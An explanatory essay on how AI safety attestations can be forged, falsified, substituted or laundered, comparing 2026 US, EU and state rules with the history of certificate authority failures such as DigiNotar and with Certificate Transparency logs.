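# Preventing Forged AI Safety Attestations: Lessons from Certificate Authority Failures

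## What an AI safety attestation is and how it can be false

An AI safety attestation is a statement, made and signed by a named party called the attester, that a particular AI model has a particular safety property. The statement might concern how often the model gave dangerous answers in a test, or whether its developer followed a stated procedure before release. The relying party is anyone who acts on the statement, such as a regulator, a business customer, or an insurer.

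Relying parties need attestations because they can seldom repeat the work behind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, notes that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Governments have also begun to ask for test results around the time a model comes out. A good result can therefore be worth a lot of money, which will tempt some people to fake one.

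A version of this problem arose on the web in the 1990s, when people who banked or shopped online needed a way to tell a real site from a copy. Engineers responded with hashes, digital signatures and certificates. Software publishers and chip makers later adopted these tools, and designs for AI attestations use them too.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Suppose a developer, Birch, wants to sell a model to a hospital, and an evaluation company, Alder, tests it. Alder gives the model the 1,000 prompts in test T and counts 20 harmful answers. It then signs a statement that, on 2 March 2026, the model with hash *h* gave harmful answers to 2% of the prompts in test T.

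A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so *h* can identify a model file of several hundred gigabytes.

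A hash identifies a file, though, not how the product behaves. If Birch rounds the model's numbers to save memory, that changes the hash but barely changes the answers. Birch could also remove a filter that screened the answers, making the product more dangerous without changing the model file or *h*.

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, large numbers that Alder generates together. Alder keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign, its software combines the private key with the statement:

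*s* = Sign(private key, statement)

The hospital checks the signature *s* with a calculation that needs no secret:

Verify(public key, statement, *s*) = valid or invalid

If anyone alters the statement after Alder has signed it, the check returns "invalid". Nobody without the private key has a practical way to produce an *s* that passes. A valid result therefore shows that somebody with that key signed exactly those words, but not that the signer was Alder, that the signing took place on 2 March, or that the words are true.

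The hospital also has to know that the public key is Alder's, since an impostor could publish a different key under Alder's name. On the web, certificate authorities (CAs) address this problem by checking who controls a name and then signing a certificate, a short statement that a given public key belongs to that name. Browser and operating system makers decide which CAs to accept and include the list, known as a root store, with their software. Certificates expire, and a CA can revoke one early by announcing that nobody should rely on it. A certificate is itself an attestation, with the CA as attester, and it can fail in the same ways as any other.

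To check the attestation, the hospital's software finds the CA in the root store and uses the CA's public key to check Alder's certificate, including whether it has expired or the CA has revoked it. The software then takes Alder's public key from the certificate and checks the signature on the statement. If Birch has handed over the model file, the software also computes the file's hash and compares it with *h*. All of this takes moments, but none of it tests whether the 2% figure is correct.

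### Five faults, and which of them a signature check exposes

An attestation is a forgery if the named attester never made it. If Alder measured 12% and somebody edits the figure to 2%, the signature no longer matches the text and the check fails. The check also fails if the forger attaches no signature, or signs with a key that no CA has certified as Alder's.

Two other kinds of forgery pass the signature check. A thief with Alder's private key can sign anything, and the signatures will verify just as Alder's own do. An impostor can also pass if a CA, through carelessness or after a break-in, has certified the impostor's key under Alder's name. The hospital is then safe only if somebody notices, the CA revokes the certificate, and the hospital's software looks up the revocation. The check also catches nothing if nobody runs it, so a PDF with Alder's logo and a percentage on it is enough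 to fool a reader who doesn't expect a signature.

A false attestation is one that Alder did sign but that is untrue. Alder might lie for a client who pays well. It might also be wrong without knowing it. The software that grades the answers could miss harmful ones in a language it handles badly, or Birch could supply a version with extra filters switched on for the test. The hospital's signature check passes in all these cases. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

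Alder could also mislead the hospital with a correct number. AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so the count of harmful answers varies from run to run. If each prompt independently has a 3% chance of drawing a harmful answer, one run of 1,000 prompts yields about 30 of them, give or take five. Over ten runs, the lowest count will typically be around 22. An evaluator who signs only that run reports a rate close to 2%, which is true of that run, although the model's real rate is 3%. The attestation is not strictly false, which is one reason it matters whether a law forbids "misleading" statements as well as false ones.

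Substitution means presenting a true attestation about one model as if it covered another. Alder's 2% figure may be accurate for the file with hash *h*, while Birch sells the hospital a later version that was retrained to be more compliant. Alder's signature is still valid, but if the hospital has the file, it can detect the swap by comparing hashes. Customers use most leading models over the internet, without access to the file, so they can't compute its hash. Some processors support remote attestation, meaning they can sign a report of the software they have loaded, which may help. If the attestation gives a product name instead of *h*, nobody can compare hashes, even with the file.

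The hospital can rely on an outdated result even if nobody has swapped the model. By September it may be running exactly the file that Alder tested in March, but people may have since found new ways to coax harmful answers out of it, or Birch may have connected it to tools that it did not have during the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion "may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks". They want every finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. The date on Alder's statement lets the hospital question whether the result is still current, but it does not show how long 2% remains a fair description.

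Laundering gives a weak claim credibility by passing it through trusted bodies that do not check it again. Suppose Birch ran test T instead of Alder, and Alder signed a statement that Birch *reports* 2%. An industry association then lists the model as "assessed", a government buyer accepts the listing, and the hospital takes the government's purchase as proof of quality. Every signature can be valid and every statement literally true, even though only Birch, the seller, ever tested the model. To find this out, the hospital has to trace the number back to whoever produced it. That is harder than checking signatures, and nobody in the chain has much reason to do it.

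So a signature check exposes crude forgeries, but the other faults need another safeguard, such as a penalty for lying or a regulator that runs its own tests. The extent of these safeguards depends on where the developer releases its model.

### The United States government

The federal scheme is formally voluntary. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

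A participating developer thus shows the government the model itself, and the agencies do the measuring. The order requires no signed attestation from anyone. Nothing in it ties the model the agencies examined to the one the developer later sells, so it doesn't protect against substitution. Developers may still end up making claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says companies could face more probing questions about training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The order sets no penalty for a false answer, although knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime under general law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to release it, so its requirements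 are not public.

Events in June cast doubt on whether the government's testing programme was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced systems, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using the new Claude Fable 5. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the testing programme had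 become an involuntary preapproval regime in practice.

This kind of power is awkward for attestations because a developer that does not know the rules cannot know what evidence would satisfy them. Axios' *AI+ Government* described federal policy as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* went further and suggested that officials were pursuing an existing feud with Anthropic more than reacting to the model. This is speculation about motive, but if it is right, no test result, however well attested, would have kept Fable available.

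Consumer law may matter more for false safety claims. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, explains that a safety claim could count as deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer. FTC policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC has not disclosed whether it is building a deception case. It plans to request information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, so it may scrutinize an evaluator's files as well as the developer's promises.

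### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and document their attempts to make them misbehave. The company vouches for the results, and the relying party is the European Commission, chiefly its AI Office.

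The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Under these powers, a test result can directly affect whether a model stays on the market. The AI Office still describes technical dialogue with companies as its first tool of choice, and it may lack the capacity to do much else. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the work.

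Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Because negligence is enough, a provider that passed on Alder's 2% without asking how Alder got it could be liable even if it believed the figure.

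The EU is also the only one of these places where a digital signature is compulsory. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, requires a qualified electronic signature on documents that companies and the Commission exchange electronically in evaluations and penalty proceedings. This is the strictest type of electronic signature in EU law and relies on a certificate from a supervised provider. If the Commission cannot verify the signature, the document does not count as received, though the sender gets a chance to correct the problem. The rule addresses forged documents, but it does not require whoever ran a test to sign the result, and a company can still validly sign a false report.

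For the other faults, the Commission's power to inspect the model itself is a better safeguard than a signature. It can demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the source code and the computers that host the model, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, because a provider that cannot see the questions will find it harder to prepare the model for them. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. There is wider disagreement about who should count as independent.

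### California and New York

The two state laws rely on public disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", those who train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, they must post a transparency report on their websites. Most developers need to include only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

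The developer therefore vouches to the public for its own results. The act does not require a signed attestation, a hash of the model or a particular score. A company could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider took part, unless its own published safety framework had promised otherwise. The company also sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so the published results could easily be outdated. The official file of the act ends with a statement in which the state's Legislative Counsel attests that nobody has altered the document since its release, but the act does not require a similar statement for the reports.

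An earlier version of the bill required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final act does not. In September 2025, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to a later Assembly analysis.

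The remaining provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation that only the state's attorney general can pursue. The ban covers all frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only the large ones. Because of the good-faith exemption, a developer that reasonably believes Alder's false 2% figure and repeats it pays no penalty. Alder pays no penalty either, because the ban applies to developers, not evaluators.

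New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended form, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of the Californian text, including the thresholds, public reports and exemption for good faith. Like the Californian law, it requires no signed attestation. New York also dropped third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. As in California, only large developers face penalties for false statements, which in New York are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These companies must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can charge $1,000 a day for false information that a company fails to correct. The disclosure statement covers owners, addresses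 and contacts, but not tests.

The New York office can write rules, and the act lets it consider additional reporting and publication requirements. California's law gives no agency comparably broad authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York could perhaps use that power to ask for signed results tied to a particular model file. It may not get the chance, because a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm regards both states' acts as prime targets.

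## Forged web certificates and stolen signing keys, 1995–2012

In 1995 Netscape, whose browser then dominated the web, released SSL, a protocol that encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. The company wanted people to feel safe sending a credit card number to a shop they had never dealt with. Encryption does little to protect them if the shop is an impostor, so the site also presents a certificate from a CA. SSL's successor, TLS, still works this way and protects sites whose addresses start with "https".

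### How a browser checks a certificate

When a customer opens a bank's site, bank.example, the bank's server typically sends two certificates. In the first, an intermediate CA has signed a statement that the public key K1 belongs to bank.example. In the second, a root CA has signed a statement that the public key K2 belongs to the intermediate CA. The root CA's public key, K3, is already in the root store on the customer's computer. CAs divide the work this way so they can keep the root private key offline and use the intermediate private key, which is easier to replace, for everyday signing.

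The browser follows the signatures upwards until it reaches a key in the root store:

Verify(K2, bank's certificate, *s1*) = valid

Verify(K3, intermediate's certificate, *s2*) = valid

It also checks that the name in the bank's certificate matches the address, that neither certificate has expired, and that the intermediate's certificate permits its holder to sign certificates for others. Without this last check, the bank could use its own certificate to vouch for any site. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the server must also prove that it holds the private key that matches K1. The browser may also check whether the CA has revoked the certificate, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The browser sends the certificate's serial number, and the CA answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

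Browsers warn users when something is wrong with a certificate, but people tend to ignore the warning. When the New Zealand bank BankDirect accidentally let a certificate expire, all but one of 300 users dismissed the warning, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA added that browsers often skipped the OCSP check or gave no clear warning when it failed.

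In the web's original trust model, any CA in the root store could vouch for any site, so a certificate for a bank's site could pass every browser check even if the bank had never dealt with the CA that signed it. A bank that bought its certificate from a careful CA was still exposed to careless ones, because an attacker could choose which CA to deceive or break into. The whole system was therefore only as secure as its weakest CA, and by 2011 browsers accepted about 600 CAs, by ENISA's count.

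The more CAs browsers accept, the more likely it is that at least one will issue a certificate to an impostor. Suppose each CA has a 0.1% chance of doing so per year, independently of the others. With ten CAs, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. With 600, it is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. Real CAs are neither equally careful nor independent, but such an accident was unlikely when browsers accepted a handful of CAs, and by 2011 one could be expected every couple of years.

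The model also gave website owners little reason to pay for a better CA. As ENISA pointed out, even people with a lot to lose, such as political activists, could not set their browser to require one.

### Early warnings, 2001–2011

In January 2001 VeriSign, then the leading CA, issued two certificates in the name of "Microsoft Corporation" to someone posing as a Microsoft employee. The certificates were for signing software, not for running websites, so their holder could have passed off a malicious program as Microsoft's. VeriSign revoked them when it discovered the mistake, but they did not include the location of its revocation list, so Windows could not check it automatically. Microsoft had to release an update that specifically blocked the two certificates. Although revocation was nominally the CA's job, in practice it depended on the company that made the relying party's software.

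In December 2008, researchers including Alexander Sotirov and Marc Stevens exposed a more fundamental problem by forging a certificate that made its holder an intermediate CA, able to vouch for any site on the web. A CA signs a certificate's hash, so the signature is equally valid on any other certificate with the same hash. Cryptographers had shown in 2004 that MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, allowed such collisions, but some CAs still used it. The researchers obtained an ordinary website certificate from one of them, RapidSSL, and copied the CA's signature onto their own certificate, which had the same MD5 hash. They gave the forged certificate an expiry date in the past so that nobody could misuse it.

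Their certificate was a forgery because RapidSSL had never agreed to make anyone a CA. It also resembled substitution, since the signature was genuine but had been made for a different document, though in this case comparing hashes would not have exposed the swap. VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for those certificates almost immediately. Other organisations took longer, and the consequences came to light in 2012.

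Comodo, a CA with roughly a quarter of the market, was vulnerable in a different way because it let resellers check who was requesting a certificate and then signed it without checking for itself. In March 2011 an intruder took over one reseller's account and obtained nine certificates, for sites including Google, Yahoo and Skype. These were also false attestations, and Comodo's reliance on its resellers was a form of laundering. Comodo noticed within hours, revoked the certificates and told the browser makers, who blocked them.

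Browser makers kept Comodo in their root stores. Removing it would have broken a large part of the web, and ENISA remarked that CAs of this size were arguably too big to fail. At the time, a CA that promptly reported a break-in and had few certificates to revoke could expect to survive.

### DigiNotar: the break-in and the silence

DigiNotar, founded in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries, was a much smaller company. It issued website certificates, "qualified" certificates for signing documents with the legal force of a handwritten signature, and certificates for Dutch government services such as citizens' logins and vehicle registration.

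*Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's final report on DigiNotar (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), describes an inner room that staff entered with a hand scan and a PIN after passing through interlocking doors. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs without giving out its keys, and employees needed a smartcard and a PIN to activate a key. Two people had to approve an ordinary certificate request.

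DigiNotar's network was far less secure. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, found outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined. All the servers that issued certificates belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and a weak password gave access to all of them. An intruder entered the outer network on 17 June 2011 and reached the segment with the CA servers on 1 July. Because the necessary keys were active, the intruder could get DigiNotar's own machines to sign certificates without stealing a key from the hardware module. DigiNotar could not produce records of when staff had activated the keys.

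The intruder issued the first fraudulent certificates on 10 July, more than 280 that day. DigiNotar had an automatic daily test that compared the certificates it issued with its office records, but it was out of order. Staff got the test working again on 19 July and found the mismatch. They started revoking certificates, but on 20 July the intruder created another 124.

By 27 July DigiNotar had revoked 332 certificates, and an outside security firm had confirmed that the intruder had reached at least one CA server. A day later, staff found that someone at an Iranian internet address had been checking the status of a fraudulent certificate. They still believed they had contained the incident. The company told neither its customers nor the authorities, although its contract with Logius, the agency that ran the government certificate scheme, required it to report serious incidents. The silence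 lasted 40 days, from 19 July to 28 August, and ended only because someone else noticed the fraud.

Fox-IT eventually identified 531 fraudulent certificates. They included 26 for Google's addresses in general, 25 for the CIA's website, and others for Skype, Facebook, Windows Update and Tor, a network that helps people avoid surveillance. Of the 531, 187 carried the name of another CA's root, though Prins believed that these were ordinary certificates that could not be used to sign others.

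The real total may be higher. DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering, so a lack of suspicious entries did not rule out further forgeries. They recognised most of the fraudulent certificates by their conspicuous names, and could have missed one in the name of an obscure Dutch company.

### DigiNotar: 300,000 addresses in Iran

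DigiNotar had no record of one of the Google certificates, so the company did not revoke it in July. From 4 August, somebody used it on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran. The impersonator could read a victim's email and capture the password or the login cookie, a small file that keeps a user signed in. Access to the email account also made it possible to reset the victim's passwords on other services, such as Facebook.

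The OCSP logs recorded browsers' requests to check the certificate's status, so they indicate how many people this may have affected. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 654,313 requests from 298,140 internet addresses before the revocation. About 95% came from Iran, which corrects the interim report's figure of more than 99%. Most of the remaining addresses sampled belonged to proxies, Tor and similar services, which people in Iran may have been using. The number of victims is uncertain because several people can share one address, one person can use several, and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 did not make OCSP requests.

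DigiNotar's server returned "good" for all 654,313 requests. Under the standard, "good" meant only that the CA had not revoked that serial number, so the server could return it for a certificate that DigiNotar had no record of issuing. Users whose browsers checked a forged certificate were therefore falsely assured that it was valid. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar began returning "revoked" for every serial number missing from its records. This replaced a list of known bad certificates with a list of known good ones, which protects users even when nobody knows which certificates an intruder has made.

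The fraud came to light through Google's browser, Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the CAs allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, a technique known as pinning, and DigiNotar was not on it. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google help forum. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar, and the company revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August.

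The mass interception had lasted 25 days. ENISA's early account said people in Iran had been spied on for about two months, but the logs do not support that figure. The account also cited Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure, who argued that activists had died because of the delay, but it gave no evidence of any deaths.

Fortunately, the attackers chose a company that also made a browser. Chrome would have accepted a DigiNotar certificate for most other sites on the list, and their owners had no way to learn that it existed. That year, engineers began to design public logs of certificates, which later allowed site owners to find forged ones.

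The DigiNotar certificates were forgeries, even though the company's own machines had signed them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found a message on one of the servers with the same signature that an intruder had left at Comodo, and several independent traces led to Iran. An anonymous hacker claimed both attacks and, according to SecurityWeek, boasted of access to "most of CAs". The shared signature supports the claim to both attacks, but it does not support the boast or establish who ran the interception.

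### DigiNotar: what the audits were worth

DigiNotar had passed its audits. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified on 1 November 2010 that the company's certificate services met the relevant European standard. The certification was valid for three years, subject to annual surveillance audits. The latest audit report was dated March 2011, three months before the break-in.

The Dutch authorities relied heavily on this opinion. Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), the district court that later heard the case, explained that Dutch law presumed a provider met the legal requirements if it had a valid certificate from an approved auditor. Dirkx (2012), in *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review by the Dutch government's internal audit service, found that every public body involved had trusted the auditor. The responsible department at the interior ministry had assumed that DigiNotar kept its systems separate, and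 relied on the auditor for the rest. OPTA, the regulator for qualified certificates, usually requested the audit report around August and had not yet asked for the one from March.

Dirkx also questioned the audits. Auditors never came unannounced. Some audits mostly covered management procedures while others examined the technology closely, but the government's supervisors attached no importance to the difference. One firm's judgment became a legal presumption, which officials then treated as a reason to look no further. As a result, DigiNotar appeared to have the backing of several institutions when only one had inspected it, though probably nobody intended to deceive.

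It is harder to say whether PricewaterhouseCoopers' certificate was a false attestation. DigiNotar probably never deserved it if the weak password and the single domain existed during the audits, but if they came later, the certificate had merely become outdated. DigiNotar's receiver, who managed its affairs after the bankruptcy, argued that no auditor had objected to the single domain. The regulator, OPTA, replied in *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that a security measure does not meet the standard just because auditors did not criticise it. OPTA said it would have found DigiNotar's systems inadequately secured even without the break-in, which suggests that a closer inspection could have uncovered the problem in time.

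The auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, was also slow to withdraw its approval. It cancelled its certification of DigiNotar on 21 September, more than three weeks after the fraud became public, citing the company's bankruptcy rather than the break-in. Anyone who looked up DigiNotar's status in the meantime would have found the certification still valid.

### DigiNotar: takeover and bankruptcy

At first the Dutch government believed that its own DigiNotar certificates were safe, and browser makers exempted them when blocking the rest. On 2 September Fox-IT reported that it could no longer rule out a compromise. The intruder had had full access to the server for government and qualified certificates, and Prins found two serial numbers there that matched no known certificate. There was no proof that the intruder had forged either kind of certificate, but the government withdrew its trust that night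 and took over running DigiNotar on 3 September.

The Dutch state had built public services on DigiNotar's certificates, so it could not simply stop accepting them as other web users could. According to Dirkx, it did not know how many certificates its bodies held, or which processes would stop without them. The government persuaded Microsoft to delay the update that would make Windows reject the certificates, for one week and only in the Netherlands. The Dutch bar association went back to exchanging documents with the courts on paper. The Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, the justice ministry's inspectorate, called the incident the national crisis organisation's first digital crisis. Dirkx judged that the government had handled it quickly and well, but also credited luck, since the news broke on a Friday and officials had the weekend to prepare.

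OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September. About 4,200 qualified certificates needed replacing, according to *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (Frantzen, 2011). Notaries and bailiffs used these certificates to register deeds. They went to court to keep them until they had replacements, and lost. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported that DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, had claimed the breach would have little material impact on its business. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 22 days after the company revoked the Google certificate.

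The receiver objected that OPTA should have investigated whether anyone had actually misused the qualified certificates. OPTA considered this irrelevant, and the Rechtbank Rotterdam agreed. An intruder had controlled the server and nobody could reconstruct what had happened on it, so OPTA could not rely on any certificate it had issued. A grace period for repairs would not have changed that. The decision was hard on customers whose certificates were genuine, but it is difficult to see an alternative. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the software might have been able to produce forgeries identical to existing certificates except for the key.

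DigiNotar's failure changed what people expected of a CA. Officials and browser makers had treated accreditation as good evidence of security and assumed that a CA could largely deal with a break-in by revoking the bad certificates. That approach had worked tolerably at Comodo but failed at DigiNotar, which, unlike Comodo, did not know what it had signed. In *DigiNotar*, van der Meulen (2013) blamed weak oversight, inattention to security, and the lack of a plan for limiting the damage. ENISA wanted CAs to report incidents quickly and browsers to treat a missing OCSP answer as a danger sign. It also questioned the basic design, in which any of hundreds of organisations could vouch for any website. Browser makers had now shown that they would remove a CA, though removing DigiNotar was fairly easy for everyone outside the Netherlands because it was small.

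### Stuxnet and Flame

Signed software had the same weaknesses. In June 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Part of it posed as drivers, programs that let an operating system control hardware. Windows accepted these drivers because they carried valid signatures made with the key of Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate in July, and within days researchers found another driver, this one signed with the key of a second Taiwanese company, JMicron.

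VeriSign's certificates correctly stated that the keys belonged to Realtek and JMicron, so better checks on applicants would not have helped. Someone had used stolen keys to forge the signatures on the drivers. It has never become public how the thieves got the keys. Before Stuxnet, many people took a valid signature from an established hardware company as a good sign that a driver was safe. Afterwards they had to consider how well each of thousands of companies guarded its key, a problem much like that of the 600 CAs.

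Revoking a stolen key is also awkward because it invalidates the owner's legitimate drivers too, unless independent evidence shows which signatures were made before the theft. A trustworthy timestamp on each signature can provide that evidence, but only if someone can establish when the theft took place.

Flame, an espionage program that researchers made public in May 2012, infected computers mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It could spread within a network by posing as a Microsoft update, with a signature that traced back to a Microsoft root key. The forgers obtained this signature by exploiting a Microsoft service that issued certificates to businesses for managing their Windows remote-access licences, not by stealing a key. The service still used MD5, so the forgers could use a collision to transfer a genuine Microsoft signature to their own certificate, as researchers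 had done with a RapidSSL signature in 2008. Stevens, who had worked on the 2008 demonstration, analysed Flame's certificate and concluded that its makers had used their own collision method rather than the published one.

The certificate dated from February 2010, 14 months after the demonstration. Microsoft had published a security advisory about MD5 at the time of the demonstration, but had overlooked its own licensing service, whose certificates were never meant for signing code. In June 2012, Microsoft blocked the intermediate CAs involved and stopped the service from issuing certificates that could sign code. The following year, it released an update that made Windows reject MD5 signatures on certificates from the public CAs in its root store.

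## Public logs of every certificate, 2011–2025

After the DigiNotar break-in, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for certificates. A bank, for example, can check whether a CA has issued a certificate in the bank's name for someone else's key. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), which engineers usually call RFC 6962, sets out the design. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, December 2021), or RFC 9162, revises it. Log operators have largely ignored the revision, but it describes the design's weaknesses more openly.

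The system depends on browsers rejecting certificates that no log has accepted. An intruder who controls a CA can still sign a certificate for a bank's site, but has to send it to a public log before those browsers will trust it.

### How a certificate gets into a log

Suppose someone requests a certificate for bank.example. Before issuing it, the CA sends a preliminary version, the precertificate, to two or more logs. The precertificate has nearly the same content as the final certificate, plus a marking that makes browsers reject it. If the applicant does not control bank.example, the CA breaks the rules by signing the precertificate, even if it never issues the final certificate.

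Before accepting a certificate, each log checks that its signatures lead to a root CA on the log's own list. This keeps out the endless junk certificates that anyone could generate, and it ties every entry to a CA that is accountable for it. The log does not check whether the applicant was really the bank named in the certificate.

The log then returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is the log operator's promise to add the entry to the public record within the maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours. The CA puts the timestamps from all the logs into the final certificate and sends it to the bank.

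The designers settled for a log's promise to add the entry because making CAs wait until it was added would have slowed down the issuing of certificates, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), an announcement by Let's Encrypt, a CA that also runs logs. The blog Educated Guesswork describes this kind of concession as part of Google's strategy. Chrome could not credibly threaten to reject unlogged certificates while much of the web still used them, so Google first had to make logging easy enough that CAs would take part.

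At regular intervals, the log adds new entries to its record and signs a summary called the signed tree head. This summary contains the time, the number of entries in the record and a single hash calculated from all those entries.

When a customer visits the bank's site, the browser checks the certificate as usual and also verifies the signatures on the timestamps, using the public keys of logs that the browser maker has approved. It does not normally query a log to confirm that the entry is there, because the query would reveal which site the customer is visiting. A valid timestamp therefore shows that a log operator has promised to publish the certificate, but not that the operator has done so.

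A monitor downloads every new entry in the logs it watches, checks that the entries produce the hash in the signed tree head, and picks out certificates for the domain names it is set to track. A bank can run its own monitor or subscribe to one. If the bank finds a certificate that it did not order, it can ask the CA to revoke the certificate and can also complain to the browser makers.

A fraudulent certificate can be in use before any monitor can see it. The 2013 specification put the longest such gap at one maximum merge delay, but Laurie and colleagues put it at two in the revised version. The delay is usually 24 hours, so a log has a day to add the entry and can then serve a tree head that is up to a day old. Two days is still much shorter than the seven weeks between DigiNotar's first fraudulent certificates and their discovery. Logs would also have helped with the clean-up, because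 they keep a copy, out of reach of an intruder on the CA's servers, of every certificate that carries honest timestamps.

### The Merkle tree

A log's operator or an intruder could later try to remove an embarrassing entry. To make removal detectable, logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, where each hash is computed from the two hashes below it.

Take a log with eight entries, *d0* to *d7*. Write H for the hash function SHA-256 and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. The log first hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains:

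*h0* = H(0 ‖ *d0*), and likewise *h1* to *h7*

*h01* = H(1 ‖ *h0* ‖ *h1*), and likewise *h23*, *h45* and *h67*

*h0123* = H(1 ‖ *h01* ‖ *h23*), and likewise *h4567*

*R8* = H(1 ‖ *h0123* ‖ *h4567*)

The 0 or 1 at the front prevents anyone from passing off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry. The root hash *R8* goes into the signed tree head.

Now suppose an auditor has the certificate *d5* and wants proof that it is in the log. The log supplies three hashes, *h4*, *h67* and *h0123*. The auditor calculates *h5* from the certificate and works upwards:

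*h45* = H(1 ‖ *h4* ‖ *h5*)

*h4567* = H(1 ‖ *h45* ‖ *h67*)

*R8* = H(1 ‖ *h0123* ‖ *h4567*)

If the result equals the root in the signed tree head, *d5* is in the log. To fake the proof for a missing certificate, the operator would have to find other values that hash to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

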